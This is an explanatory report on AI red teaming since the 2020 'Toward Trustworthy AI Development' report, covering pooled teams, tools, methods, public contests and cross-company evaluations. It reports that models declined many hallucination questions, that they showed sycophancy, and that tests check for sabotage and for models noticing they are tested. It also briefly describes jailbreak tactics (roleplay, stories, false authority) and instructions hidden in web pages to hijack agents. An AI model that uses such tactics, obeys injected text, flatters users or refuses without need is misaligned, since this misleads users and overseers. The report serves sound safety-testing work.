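# Shared red-teaming methods and pooled red teams in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development"

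## What did the 2020 report recommend on red teaming, and why?

Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. The name comes from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security and cybersecurity professionals borrowed the term, and AI developers took it from them, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At an AI company, a red team might try to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, or work out how a fraudster would use a new image generator.

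*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) makes ten recommendations to the AI field, the second of which is that developers should run red-teaming exercises on their own systems and share best practices and tools for doing so. The discussion of that recommendation goes further, suggesting that several developers could share a red team, which could also serve organisations too small to keep their own. In 2021, some of the same authors returned to the idea and proposed a version closer to an independent third party.

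### From ethics principles to verifiable claims

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, industry labs and civil society groups discussed trust in AI development. That subject proved too wide, so during writing the organisers narrowed it to whether outsiders can check what developers say about their systems. The report has 59 authors, from OpenAI, Google, Cambridge, Oxford and some two dozen other institutions. Specialists drafted the subsections on their own fields, and authors other than the five leads did not necessarily endorse the whole report.

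By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles. Brundage and colleagues welcomed these but thought them weak, because they are not binding, are often too vague to guide action, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows them. They noted that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that make flying safe, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. AI had very few equivalents of these safeguards.

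"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed verifiable claims as a remedy, defining them as falsifiable statements that people can evaluate using evidence and arguments. A developer's promise to follow a specified protocol for handling user data is much easier to test than a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is hard to check. Verifiable claims were meant for competitors as well as the public, since a developer that cannot check whether its rivals follow good practice has a reason to cut corners itself.

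The ten recommendations are ways to produce such evidence. Three concern software (audit trails, interpretability research, and privacy-preserving machine learning) and three concern hardware (secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding of computing power for academics). The other four are institutional (third-party audits, red teaming, bounties, and sharing information about AI incidents in which a system caused or could have caused harm).

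Third-party audits and bounty programmes are easy to confuse with red teaming. In an audit, an independent assessor checks whether a developer's conduct or system matches stated claims, rules or norms, whereas a red team looks for flaws that nobody has yet identified. A bounty programme pays any outsider who reports a flaw, whereas a red team has fixed members and a set task. When Brundage and colleagues contrast red teaming with bounties, they describe it as a use of a company's internal resources. They start from the in-house team and treat a shared one as an addition to it.

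### Why red teaming, and what it has to show

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers struggle with "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody on the project has thought of, including weaknesses that a malicious actor might exploit. They cite as evidence the number of cases in which AI systems had already caused or threatened harm, through accidental failure or deliberate misuse. A developer who wants to claim that a system is safe or secure therefore needs a process for finding unforeseen risks. People who did not build the system may find it easier to think like an attacker, and computer security already had professionals who did this routinely.

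By 2020 a growing number of industry labs had set up AI red teams, but their practices were at an early stage. Few developers had staff with experience in threat modelling (working out who might cause harm with or to a system, by what means and with what effect) or in adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs that make models fail). "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" therefore called for red-teaming experiments both within organisations and across them. The subsection covers only safety and security because those were the areas its contributors knew, but a red team could equally look for bias.

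"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" adds that knowing a lab has a red team can make the lab's safety claims more credible only to the extent that effective red-teaming practices exist and the lab demonstrably uses them.

Suppose a company releases a language model and announces, "We tested this model for misuse." Outsiders know only that the company has a red team, whose job is to attack the company's systems. They do not know whether the team attacked this model or an earlier version, whether it spent an afternoon or three months, whether it looked for misuse involving spam or weapons, or whether anyone acted on the results. Almost nothing an outsider could discover would prove the announcement false, so it hardly counts as a verifiable claim.

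Now suppose the company publishes its method, scope and findings, replacing the original sentence with several narrower claims that could each turn out to be wrong. Five testers, two of them from outside the company, spent six weeks testing the model for phishing emails and election disinformation in English and Spanish. They did not test it for malicious code. They got a usable phishing email in 40 of 200 attempts, and after the company retrained the model, the figure fell to 6. An outside researcher can repeat the phishing attempts on the released model and see whether the rate holds. A bank worried about malicious code can see that nobody tested for it. A disinformation specialist may object that six weeks with no native Spanish speaker on the team was not a serious test.

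Safety engineers describe this difference in terms of claims, arguments and evidence, which Brundage and colleagues explain in an appendix. In the first case the company supplied only a claim. In the second it also supplied evidence (the results) and most of an argument linking that evidence to the claim (testers with this skill, time and access would probably have found a serious flaw of this type).

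Publishing a detailed list of successful attacks would help attackers and perhaps competitors. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" treats both concerns as legitimate, but not as reasons to avoid scrutiny. It partly addresses them in its recommendation on audits. An auditor could see restricted material in confidence, and the report suggests that auditors might assess the quality of other mechanisms, including red teaming. The public would then not need to read every finding, as long as someone independent of the developer had done so.

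"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" acknowledges that even a well-documented exercise would leave much unsettled. Its title refers to "supporting" verifiable claims, a word chosen over "ensuring", and the report gives three reasons why such claims do not guarantee responsible conduct. First, narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but society usually cares about the broad ones. For example, a count of six phishing emails in 200 attempts can be checked, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe in general. Second, people may not check a claim even when they could, because customers choose products for convenience or out of habit. Third, even if someone shows a claim to be false, the people harmed by the system may lack the power to force a correction. The report points to regulation as a remedy, particularly for this last problem.

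### Three proposals of different sizes

Later accounts tend to run together three things that these authors proposed at different times and with different degrees of commitment.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* formally recommends only the smallest of its proposals on red teaming, that organisations developing AI run red team exercises to explore the risks of their systems and share best practices and tools. A company could comply fully using only its own employees, provided it told others how the team worked. The recommendation does not call for a shared team or a third party, and it sets no standard for how much a developer should disclose. In the accompanying announcement, *Improving verifiability*, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the report's ten mechanisms in future, but did not name them.

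The surrounding discussion goes further, though more tentatively. Because AI systems differ so much, Brundage and colleagues think in-house expertise is valuable for any organisation that can afford it. But they also think it is worth experimenting with a community of AI red-teaming professionals from different organisations and backgrounds. The community should focus on a fairly well-defined part of AI that matters to several developers, because AI as a whole would be too broad. It could publish best practices, analyse case studies together, hold workshops on emerging problems and argue for policies that make red teaming more effective.

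"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" describes three expected benefits of a pooled red team. Its members would see many systems and gain broad knowledge of the field, which would let them recognise common lines of attack and make periodic recommendations, even to organisations outside the group. Developers would share the cost, so smaller ones could use a better red team than they could afford alone, if they could afford one at all. Closer contact could also make it easier to share information about security incidents.

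These benefits do not all require the same institution, a point the 2020 report does not address. Specialists employed by separate companies can deliver the first and third by meeting at workshops and writing up what they have learned. The second requires a pooled red team in the full sense, one whose cost or work several developers share, with staff, a budget and access to the systems of whoever has paid. A published guide would give a start-up some help with a new model, but the start-up would still need someone to attack the model. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists the companies under audit, the large firms in the industry and taxpayers as possible funders of audits, but it names no funder or employer for the shared red team. It does raise the questions of scope and proprietary information, and it suggests that if collaboration proves too hard, developers should set up common resources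 and outlets for whatever is not proprietary.

The third proposal came in December 2021, when Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, summarised and updated the longer report for the journal *Science*. The twelve authors observed that AI red teams still existed mostly inside large industry and government labs, with some similar work by academics and consultants. Exchange of experience between organisations was uncommon, although more people had begun to publish threat models of AI systems. They again saw room for a community of experts, and thought it could grow naturally out of the one in cybersecurity, with the proviso that AI systems learn from data and are increasingly general, and so demand new kinds of expertise. (The first half of that thought has lasted: *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) is an argument for merging AI and cyber red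 teams, partly because the latter already have formal rules of engagement and mature tools.)

In 2021, a *Science* article by Avin and colleagues added one sentence to the proposal, suggesting that an independent third party could do the red teaming to address antitrust concerns. The idea came from Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), which had warned that red teaming shared between competitors might expose commercially sensitive information. So the *Science* article proposed the third party as a legal precaution, and it doesn't mention sharing costs or small firms.

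Those ideas reappeared in the press announcement, University of Cambridge's *Community of ethical hackers needed to prevent AI's looming 'crisis of trust'* (2021). The main reason it gives for using a third party is independence. A few big companies can red-team their own products, but this creates ethical conflicts. An outside community could examine new systems independently and share its findings for the benefit of all developers. The university also described a "global resource" that could offer high-quality red teaming to small start-ups and research labs, whose systems might one day be everywhere. Shahar Avin, the lead author, described ethical hackers whom developers would call in to attack any new AI system or work out how someone might abuse it.

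This is far from what the 2020 report recommended. Developers have far more reason to resist sharing findings, which tell others what went wrong with a particular product, than sharing methods, which tell others how to test. A company that publishes its testing guide has carried out part of the recommendation but has contributed nothing to the global resource.

### The precedents

Brundage and colleagues could point to two examples of cooperation that already existed, and neither was a shared red team.

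One was the contact between developers of language models in 2019. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. Concerned about misuse, the company released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the research and discussions during those months. OpenAI talked to researchers who had built similar models, including the team behind GROVER at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. That team did in-depth threat modelling and discussed the results with other researchers, including OpenAI's. Four outside institutions studied GPT-2. One examined how terrorists and extremists might use it, another examined how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the other two studied its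 biases and the detection of its output.

The account is also a reasonable example of how to publish a red team's method, scope and findings. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. They monitored public forums and reported finding talk of misuse there but no direct misuse. They added that this method could not rule out activity by states and other highly skilled groups, so a sceptical reader can see which gap in the evidence to question.

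OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 is less encouraging as a model for a pooled team. Each partnership took extensive negotiation over legal terms, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was no standard way to share models. Every additional partner raised the risk of a leak. Before the first announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other labs were about to publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got. Solaiman and colleagues proposed vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, and they asked for better channels between labs. Six of them were also among the 59 people who wrote "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" the following year, so its call for collaboration came partly from people who had just tried it and found it laborious.

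The other precedent came from cybersecurity. ATT&CK is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against computer systems, and Brundage and colleagues cited it in arguing that sharing incidents is beneficial. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the American non-profit research organisation began ATT&CK in 2013 to record how well-resourced intruders behaved inside corporate Windows networks. The project's leader described its origin in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. During an exercise at MITRE's Fort Meade site, observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers. They asked it to change its tactics, but found that they had no common language for describing the changes. The organisers turned to records of actual attacks, and by the end of the exercise they had a spreadsheet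 that listed intrusion techniques in agreed terms. MITRE later released it to the public.

ATT&CK gave separate red teams a common vocabulary for comparing their work with each other's and with what real intruders do, without having to merge or open their systems to rivals. It fits the recommendation on sharing practices and tools better than it fits the idea of a pooled team. ATT&CK also depended on a stock of real attacks to describe, and AI developers in 2020 had far fewer. Monitoring of GPT-2 had found people discussing misuse, most of them with little understanding of the technology, but hardly any attacks.

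## Have developers shared their red-teaming methods and tools?

Developers have published a lot about red teaming since 2020. Anyone can download the software Microsoft and Anthropic use to test their own models, and OpenAI and Microsoft have described how they organise their exercises. But developers have not agreed on how to run or report a test, so failure rates from two developers may measure different things even when both used the same software.

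### Tools

In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, a toolkit that automates parts of red teaming, such as sending large numbers of test prompts to a model and scoring the replies. Microsoft (2024) said it was sharing the tool because security in generative AI had to be "a collaborative effort". Microsoft's *PyRIT* now has a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand and a library for programmers. It works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Microsoft's own services, and people outside the company contribute code. Microsoft (2025) has also built it into Foundry, its commercial platform for AI applications.

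*Inspect*, from May 2024, is a more general framework made by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. An Inspect test has a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model in one or more steps, and a scorer that grades the result. The institute also worked with two outside organisations on a public collection of ready-made tests. The collection held dozens of tests when Allaire introduced it in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, and more than 200 by the time of the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271*.

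Anthropic followed in October 2025 with Petri, which it presented as a way to test a hunch about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others in the industry would regard its results as neutral. Anthropic reported that the UK institute had by then made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

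Petri has a separate component for each job in a red team exercise. A test begins with a seed, a short description of a situation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can write their own. One of the included seeds describes a user in a manic episode and tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

A language model called the auditor reads the seed, invents the user, writes the background instructions and holds a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor can simulate tools for the target and rewind the conversation to try another direction. The conversation lasts at most 30 turns unless the person running the test changes the limit. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the target from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as whether it did something dangerous or realised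 it was being tested. The judge cites particular messages to justify each score, and a person can check the scores against the transcript.

The three models need not come from the same developer. In an example from Petri's documentation, one Claude model questions OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and another Claude model grades the conversation. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues wanted, which was for competitors to be able to check each other's claims.

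Human review of the results is the step most easily left out. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. More than half of those 18 used AI to score the answers. CSET found no tool that explicitly provided for human scoring, and no documentation that discussed how reliable the AI scores were. A team that reports these scores without reading the transcripts is therefore relying entirely on one model's scoring of another.

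### Methods

OpenAI's fullest account of its red-teaming methods is *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which covers testing by people from outside the company. Company staff begin by drawing up a threat model, because they see early results first. They then recruit testers who know the relevant fields and who may add to it. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI was more concerned about misinformation and bias.

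The next decision is which version of the model or product testers may use. OpenAI distinguishes between early models without safeguards, models with some safeguards, models with all of them, and the released product. An early model can reveal abilities that safeguards will later hide, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Tests of the released product show exactly what users will encounter, but they take place after people have started using it.

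OpenAI asks testers to record each prompt and response, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. These records can then become automatic tests. For example, testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more requests like the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E had refused the ones that broke the rules or rewritten them adequately. OpenAI could repeat the test cheaply on later versions without recalling the original testers.

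*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 Microsoft operations covering over 100 products. It describes each operation under the same headings, which are the system, the person the team imitated, the tactics and techniques, the weakness and the impact. The team did not always imitate an attacker. In one operation, it imitated an ordinary user of an image generator and asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the gender of the people in them by hand. Another team could repeat most of that test from the description alone.

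Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from the harm a product could do and work backwards, since the same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. PyRIT let Bullwinkel's team test far more than they could by hand, but they still relied on people to decide what to test. People also judged specialised answers, because AI scorers can recognise hate speech but are less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

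A newcomer could plan a decent red-teaming exercise from these two papers, but neither company offers its practice as a standard. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the developer. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several open questions for the field, including how to standardise red teaming so that organisations can explain their methods and findings to each other.

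### A partly common vocabulary

MITRE's ATT&CK knowledge base gave cybersecurity teams common terms for intrusions. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI models. Microsoft's red team labels its tactics and techniques with entries from both wherever it can, so readers at other companies can look up what type of attack the team tried.

This vocabulary is much less helpful for harms other than security breaches. In the test with the secretary and the boss, the only ATLAS entry described how the team had gained access to the model and did not mention gender bias. Microsoft defines its categories of harmful content with its Office of Responsible AI, under a company standard, and another developer may define them differently.

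The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, has tried to settle what red teaming itself means. Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Four case studies show how much this definition allows:

- Microsoft had more than 50 of its own experts test Bing Chat in weekly rounds.
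- OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4.
- Google DeepMind used one language model to write about 500,000 questions for another.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on a single type of risk.

Anthropic described red teaming as "more art than science" and hoped to standardise it so that people could compare models. Developers can use the Forum's definition to confirm that they are discussing the same broad activity, but it doesn't cover how to do it well.

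### From published methods to best practice

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises. The exercises covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a group of models that visitors tested at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six exercises took place before PyRIT, Inspect and Petri were released.

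The testers were selected experts, members of the public or other language models. Two developers reported six or seven months of red teaming before release, whereas crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept producing whichever harm was easiest, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested.

Disclosure varied just as much. Developers published examples of harmful output from three of the six exercises, but a complete set of attacks (38,961) from only one. None published the full cost, which would have helped outsiders judge whether they could afford a similar exercise. Every exercise found problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

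For this reason Feffer and colleagues warned of "security theater", measures that reassure people without necessarily making them safer. If a company does not say what its team tested, found and fixed, the exercise becomes a stamp of approval. They acknowledged that they could see only what companies had disclosed, and that in every case red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They objected to treating red teaming as an answer to every risk, and proposed questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. At a minimum, they wanted reports to state the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests it ran.

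Their survey also suggests that a common standard is hard to write because people define many harms differently. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms of this kind, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the survey classified as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. When definitions differ, two competent teams could disagree about whether the same answer is a failure.

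Despite the new tools and papers, participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged at a CSET workshop in December 2024 that there were no best practices for red teaming. Companies' secrecy about their testing was understandable but made good practices harder to spread. CSET suggested that a standards body such as the American National Institute of Standards and Technology collect and publish best practices. CSET's survey of tools, published after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, still found few established standards.

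Developers might also standardise methods that are too narrow. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects how models, users and organisations interact. They propose that red teams question a project at every stage from conception to retirement, starting with whether it needs AI at all.

Microsoft's experience supports part of this argument. One of its operations found a serious security hole in an AI video application, caused by an outdated video-processing component that a test of the model alone would have missed. Similarly, Petri has an add-on called Dish that, according to Meridian Labs, tests a model inside the software that surrounds it in real use. Neither example involves asking whether a company should build the product. This broader kind of red teaming also makes it harder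 to compare models, as Anthropic hopes to do, because an exercise that closely fits one company's product and staff is difficult to repeat at another.

### Why the same tool can give different results

Suppose two developers use the same tool to test whether their chatbots will help with fraud. Unknown to them, the chatbots are identical. Each developer runs 200 scenarios.

Developer A uses the tool to simulate an ordinary customer and tests the finished product with its filters on. It tries each scenario once and counts a failure only if the chatbot writes a complete scam message. It reports 2 failures, or 1% of scenarios.

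Developer B has the tool play an experienced fraudster and tests the chatbot with its filters off. It makes 25 attempts at each scenario and counts the scenario as a failure if any attempt produces even partial help. It reports failures in 157 scenarios, or 79%.

The table shows A's test being changed one step at a time, with earlier changes kept, until it matches B's. For simplicity, the table assumes that all scenarios are equally hard and all attempts are independent.

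| Change | Chance of failure per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected failures out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Developer A's test) | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Access: filters off | 2% | 1 | 4 |
| Effort: 25 attempts, and any failure counts | 2% | 25 | 79 |
| Scoring: partial help counts | 4% | 25 | 128 |
| Threat model: experienced fraudster (Developer B's test) | 6% | 25 | 157 |

Effort makes the largest difference. If a chatbot has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, it has about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of getting through 25 attempts without failing, so it fails in about 40% of the scenarios. Neither developer has done anything wrong. A estimated what a customer might see, and B estimated what a determined criminal could get out of the unprotected model. But anyone who compared A's 1% with B's 79% would conclude that A's chatbot was much safer.

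Petri's users make similar choices when they pick the seeds, target, conversation length, judge and scoring dimensions. Two runs with identical settings will still differ because the auditor does not follow a fixed script.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are sound if both failure rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. They found that red-teaming studies commonly compare quantities that should not be compared, much like comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Running more prompts does not help, because a larger sample makes the estimates more precise but not more comparable.

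Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the value of a perfect score as evidence depends on how rare the failures are. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance, so a clean run hardly helps a developer tell them apart. For failure rates of one in 100 and one in 200, the chances are about 0.5% and 7%, so the same result is good evidence for the lower rate. A developer that reports "no failures in 520 prompts" has therefore given useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

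Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented cases, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. That team's failure to break a model is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm in a fixed test, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the team could also break 90% of safe models, its failure would give no evidence about whether the model was safe. Readers cannot tell from a published success rate which of these teams did the testing.

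Tools with fixed tests, such as NVIDIA's Garak, remove some of this variation, but CSET notes that they also fix the threat model and cannot easily follow a conversation or adapt to new attacks. To get comparable results from broader tests, developers would have to agree beforehand on the threat model, access, effort and scoring, or publish those details fully enough for someone else to run one developer's test on another's model.

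## Do shared red teams exist, and can smaller developers use them?

No group of AI developers appears to jointly employ a standing red team, which the 2020 report proposed as a way to spread the cost. Developers have instead provided models for public contests, offered prize money and, in one case, tested each other's models. A small developer can join some of these arrangements, but will struggle to get experts to attack its model before release unless it can pay them.

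### What a shared team would save

A hypothetical red team of six people costs $3 million a year, and each member works 46 weeks, for a total of 276 person-weeks. If ten developers share the team equally, each pays $300,000 and gets 27.6 person-weeks, enough for the whole team to spend 4.6 weeks on one model.

A week of one tester's time costs about $10,900 whether or not a developer shares the team. Sharing saves money because the developer doesn't have to hire all six people. With $300,000, a small developer could employ one tester a little over half-time, and that tester might know a lot about fraud but nothing about biology or malicious code. Employing all six specialists would take another $2.7 million, and if the developer released one model a year, they would have little to do for most of the year.

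If the ten releases fall evenly through the year, no developer has to wait for the team. But if four developers finish their models in the same week, the team starts on the fourth model after 13.8 weeks and finishes it after 18.4. Dividing the team between the four would not help, because each developer would have one and a half testers and all would wait 18.4 weeks for full results. A second team of six would cut the total time to 9.2 weeks but double every member's fee. A developer that faces a three-month queue while its rivals release models has a strong reason to skip the test.

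Small developers can also buy testing by the day. One supplier on the UK government's Digital Marketplace lists AI safety work, including red teaming, at £700 to £3,000 "a unit a day". The invented team costs about $2,200 per person per day, which is not far from this supplier's prices. A firm like this shares its specialists among many clients, much as a pool would among its members. But its clients don't have to tell each other what the testers found.

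### Public exercises

The best-known attempt to test several developers' models together took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023) described it for the White House as the first public event of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran it on a platform built by Scale AI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

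Participants chose from a board of challenges, such as getting a model to state something false or reveal private information. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the official summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The most successful tactics were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People asked the model to play a role or write a story, or spoke with authority on a subject until it agreed with something untrue. The organisers inferred that users could cause the same failures by accident.

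The results were much less useful for judging any one developer. The published conversations omitted developers' names. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied products with additional safety layers. The exercise could therefore show how language models tend to fail, but customers could not use it to choose between models.

The next year's event focused on reporting flaws in a single model, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains. The model was OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and 495 hackers took part in testing it. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel of institute staff from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid people who showed that the model's documentation needed to change.

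Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose that public bodies organise such exercises regularly. They draw on three from late 2024, all involving Humane Intelligence:

- An online exercise with the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models give harmful meal advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal the endings of films.
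- The 30 highest scorers supplied the testers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference. Four owners of AI models or applications had applied to have their office software tested. Two teams looked for six categories of risk and also judged whether NIST's list of risks was a useful guide for red teaming.
- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the third, which looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

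The second exercise comes closest to a pooled red team that small developers could use, because the owners applied and outsiders did the testing. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this model can support small and medium-sized firms that could not otherwise meet their responsibilities, and that other countries could copy it. They offer little evidence for this. They report that the exercises produced meaningful results, but give no failure rates or costs, and do not say how large the four owners were or whether the owners fixed anything.

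Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more basic criticism in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, and found that the public could evaluate only systems that companies had already built. A participant can show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but has no say in whether the company should build a medical chatbot or what data it should use. Singh and colleagues still value the events as public education. The timing is also a practical problem for small developers, because a serious flaw is cheaper to fix before the product is finished, and an annual conference is unlikely to fall at the right moment.

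### Arrangements made by the developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. They published the results that August under a shared title, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Each company used its in-house tests and relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that the other could run its tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

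OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

Both companies published some results favorable to their competitor, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the findings. The exchange also directly addressed the 2020 report's worry that developers cannot check whether rivals follow good practice. But both sides need something to offer, and a start-up with one model and no testing staff has little to trade with OpenAI.

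Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, brings outsiders into one company's work. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team when its own staff lack a language or a technical skill. NYU (2026) reported receiving $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for the University of Washington. If all 18 labs received that amount, the gifts came to $450,000, or 15% of the yearly cost of the invented team.

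The alliance resembles the community of professionals proposed in the 2020 report, and it may produce methods that everyone can use. But Microsoft did not offer in its announcement to test other developers' systems, so a small company would benefit only from what the researchers publish.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, serves several developers at once. On its Arena, members of the public compete for prizes by trying to make AI models break their rules. In a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, excluding the cost of building and running the contest.

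Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 competition, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Contestants hide instructions in material such as web pages, hoping an AI agent will read and follow them. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. The public Arena uses only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for frontier developers, sometimes with the safeguards off. Testers in these arenas are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

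The Arena is the existing arrangement closest to a pooled red team. Several developers pay for it, the same people attack several models, and good testers can move on to paid work. But it depends on volunteers, who may leave. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical skill than testing chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

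### Help for small developers

No public programme appears to offer small developers of AI models a free or subsidised team of human experts on demand. The closest is a Singaporean service, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), that introduces companies to specialist testers, who may offer red teaming among other methods. A pilot paired 17 companies with 16 testing firms. The introductions are free, but the testers may charge. In 2025 the foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, said it was working towards paying part of the fees, with preference for testing done in Singapore.

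OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) confirms that the sandbox covers applications built on AI models but not the underlying models. A clinic with a chatbot could therefore take part, but a start-up seeking a red team for a language model it had trained could not. Participants publish a case study of how they tested, but the results stay between the company and the tester, so other developers don't learn what flaws were found.

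European developers can get a discount on some testing. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes sites that the EU and its member states fund jointly. LNE, a French testing laboratory, offers reduced prices through the scheme in farming, healthcare, manufacturing and smart cities. Neither the Commission nor LNE describes the service as red teaming. TechIntelPro's *TrojAI Launches Free AI Red Team Report Card for Model Security* reports a free automated check from a company that sells security software, and any developer can download the shared tools that larger companies use. With both the free check and the shared tools, someone still has to decide what to test and interpret the results.

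More subsidies alone would not solve the problem, because there are too few testers. In May 2026, when Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, the AI Verify Foundation said that technical testing services "remain in short supply", according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). If governments paid for more tests without training more testers, small developers might have to wait longer for tests.

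| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the targets | Who sees the findings | Can a small developer join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Organisers and sponsors | Organisers, with eight developers | The public, without developers' names | Some smaller firms took part |
| Security conference exercise, 2024 | A non-profit and a US government partner | Owners apply and organisers select | Owners and organisers, with little published | Yes, by application |
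| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each pays for its own tests | The two companies | The public, in summary | No |
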